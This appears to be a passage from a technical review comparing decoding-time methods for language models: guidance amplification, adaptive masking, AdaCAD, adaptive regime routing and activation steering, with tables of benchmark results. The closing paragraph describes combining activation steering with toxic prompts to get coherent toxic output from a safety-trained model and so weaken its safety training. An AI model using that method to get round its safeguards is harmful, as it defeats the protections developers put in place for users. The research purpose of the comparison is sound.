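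Karras and colleagues point out the similarity to contrastive decoding with a large and a small language model. In O'Brien and Lewis's tests, contrastive decoding improved reasoning at mild strengths but worsened factual recall. It cannot strengthen an instruction as intended, because both models receive the same instruction and much of its effect cancels out. At best, a developer could combine it with instruction amplification to recover some of the lost quality, which would require another model pass.

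This account of guidance also suggests why amplification helps less in text than in images. Removing an instruction from a language model's prompt does not make its writing much worse, so moving away from the uninstructed prediction does little to improve the writing in general. It mainly pushes the output towards the instruction, which brings side effects.

Li, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Classifier-Free Guidance via Dynamic Low-Confidence Masking*, build a weaker reference for masked diffusion language models. At each step, the program copies the text and again masks the revealed tokens in which the model has least confidence. The model's prediction from this copy is the reference. In their main experiments, the researchers masked 70% of the revealed tokens.

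The formula amplifies the difference between the full prediction, which is conditioned on the model's doubtful choices, and a reference that is not. This makes the next tokens depend more heavily on those choices, although the paper describes it as making the model reconsider them. The stronger dependence could make an answer more consistent, but it could also lead the model to build on an early mistake.

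Two studies of LLaDA-8B disagree about the results.

| Test | Study | No guidance (%) | Standard guidance (%) | Adaptive masking (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | Li and colleagues | 70.7 | 70.8 | 73.5 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | *Global Context Guidance* | 46.7 | 36.7 | 34.7 |
| ARC (science questions) | Li and colleagues | 45.5 | 46.3 | 47.8 |
| ARC (science questions) | *Global Context Guidance* | 43.3 | 42.4 | 45.7 |

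Adaptive masking slightly improved science scores in both studies, but it raised mathematics scores by almost three points in one and lowered them by twelve in the other. The mathematics scores without guidance also differ greatly, so the settings were not the same. The second study rebuilt the method from its published description to compare it with its own, which may also have put adaptive masking at a disadvantage. It is therefore doubtful that adaptive masking protects reasoning. Opposite prompts remain the better-supported change of reference for instructions, since they at least improved the balance between on-topic answers and plainly worded off-topic refusals.

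### Letting disagreement set the strength

A fixed γ has the largest effect where the two predictions differ most, but it also exaggerates small differences throughout an answer. *AdaCAD* (2024), designed for questions that come with a passage, adjusts the strength at every token. It sets the strength to one plus the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two predictions, a measure that is zero when the distributions are identical and largest when they have no token in common. Decoding is therefore almost normal where the passage makes little difference.

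Jiang and colleagues argue that disagreement alone doesn't show which prediction to trust. If the passage is wrong and the model's memory is right, any γ above 1 makes the error worse. Their method, adaptive regime routing, compares the probability of the top token in each prediction. If that probability is higher with the passage, the method sets γ above 1 to amplify the passage's effect. Otherwise, it sets γ below 1, which moves the prediction back towards the model's memory. The divergence, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, determines how far γ moves from 1 in either direction.

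Each method was tested on 400 questions of each of three kinds and on four standard question sets. The table shows the share of answers that matched exactly, averaged over Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-2-13B.

| Method | Only the passage is right (%) | Only memory is right (%) | Both are right (%) | Standard questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding, γ = 1 | 81.7 | 3.1 | 81.8 | 35.9 |
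| Fixed γ = 2 | 46.0 | 0.4 | 38.8 | 15.1 |
| *AdaCAD* | 77.3 | 2.0 | 76.8 | 34.0 |
| Adaptive regime routing | 83.3 | 22.1 | 85.2 | 35.5 |

Setting the strength by disagreement avoided most of the harm from a fixed γ of 2, but ordinary decoding still did slightly better in every column. Only the method that could also weaken the passage's influence brought a clear gain. The gain came mainly on questions where the passage was wrong, and the models still answered more than three quarters of those incorrectly. The method didn't raise the average score on the standard questions, and Qwen2.5-7B's score on one of those sets fell from 60% to 48%.

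Some of the gain from adaptive routing may come simply from relying less on the passage. With a fixed γ of 0.75, Llama-3-8B answered 18% of the questions on which only its memory was right, compared with 4.5% at γ = 1 and 33% with adaptive routing.

Neither rule suits a safety instruction without changes. In the three-token safety example, the instruction raises the probability of "Sorry" from about 20% to 39%, and the predictions with and without the instruction still overlap heavily. *AdaCAD* would therefore set γ below 1.04, which would raise "Sorry" only to about 40%. Its rule amplifies an instruction least when the instruction has a weak effect, which is when a developer is most likely to want amplification.

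Adaptive routing would slightly weaken the instruction. The model's top choice is "Sure" with or without the instruction, but its probability is 80% without it and 60% with it. Because the instruction makes the model less confident, the program would set γ to about 0.96 and lower "Sorry" to 38%. Confidence may be a reasonable guide to whether a passage is true, but a developer's safety rule should apply even when the model is more confident without it.

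### Training the behaviour in, or steering activations

Mu and colleagues' results suggest that a developer who can retrain the model may not need amplification. Cideron and colleagues showed with music that training can build amplification's effect into the model. But training can also reduce variety and harm calibration. A developer who changes a safety rule may also have to train the model again, while amplification can use the new rule at once.

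Activation steering changes the model's internal values, or activations, as it writes. Developers first record the activations for pairs of texts that differ mainly in one property, such as positive and negative sentiment, and average the differences to get a steering vector. They then add this vector, multiplied by λ, to the activations during generation. This takes one pass per token, but it requires access to the model's internals. Like amplification, steering exaggerates a difference between two conditions, but λ can't be converted to γ.

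*Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2025) compared steering with prompting on summaries written by 13 models with up to 70 billion parameters. It did not test amplification. Each steering vector came from 100 pairs of texts. The table shows the average sentiment of summaries by the 1-billion-parameter Llama, where positive numbers mean more positive language.

| Method | Average sentiment |
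|---|---|
| Neutral prompt | −0.08 |
| Prompt asking for an optimistic summary | 0.27 |
| Steering, λ = 1 | 0.20 |
| Steering, λ = 2 | 0.79 |

Steering could be much more effective than prompting in small models, but the two were about equally effective in larger ones. Prompting hardly affected summary quality, while strong steering reduced it in every model, typically at strengths above 2. The summaries first included invented facts that suited the requested property, and at higher strengths they repeated words associated with it. Larger models could be steered more strongly before their writing deteriorated.

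Combining prompting with steering gave a better balance. With a matching prompt, Gemma 12B reached a sentiment of about 0.5 at λ = 0.5, whereas steering alone needed about three times that strength. Similarly, a developer considering amplification could improve the wording of the instruction before increasing γ.

Steering can also change more than the intended property. A vector for toxic language made Qwen 32B's summaries more negative, but a vector for sentiment did not make them noticeably more toxic.

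The toxicity tests are the closest of these experiments to safety, but in them Braun and colleagues tried to make safety-trained models behave worse. Steering alone produced toxic summaries only at high strengths, where the writing also broke down. When they also asked for toxic summaries in the prompt, the 3-billion-parameter Llama produced them at moderate strengths, and the text remained coherent. Anyone with access to a model's internals could therefore combine steering and prompting to weaken its safety training.
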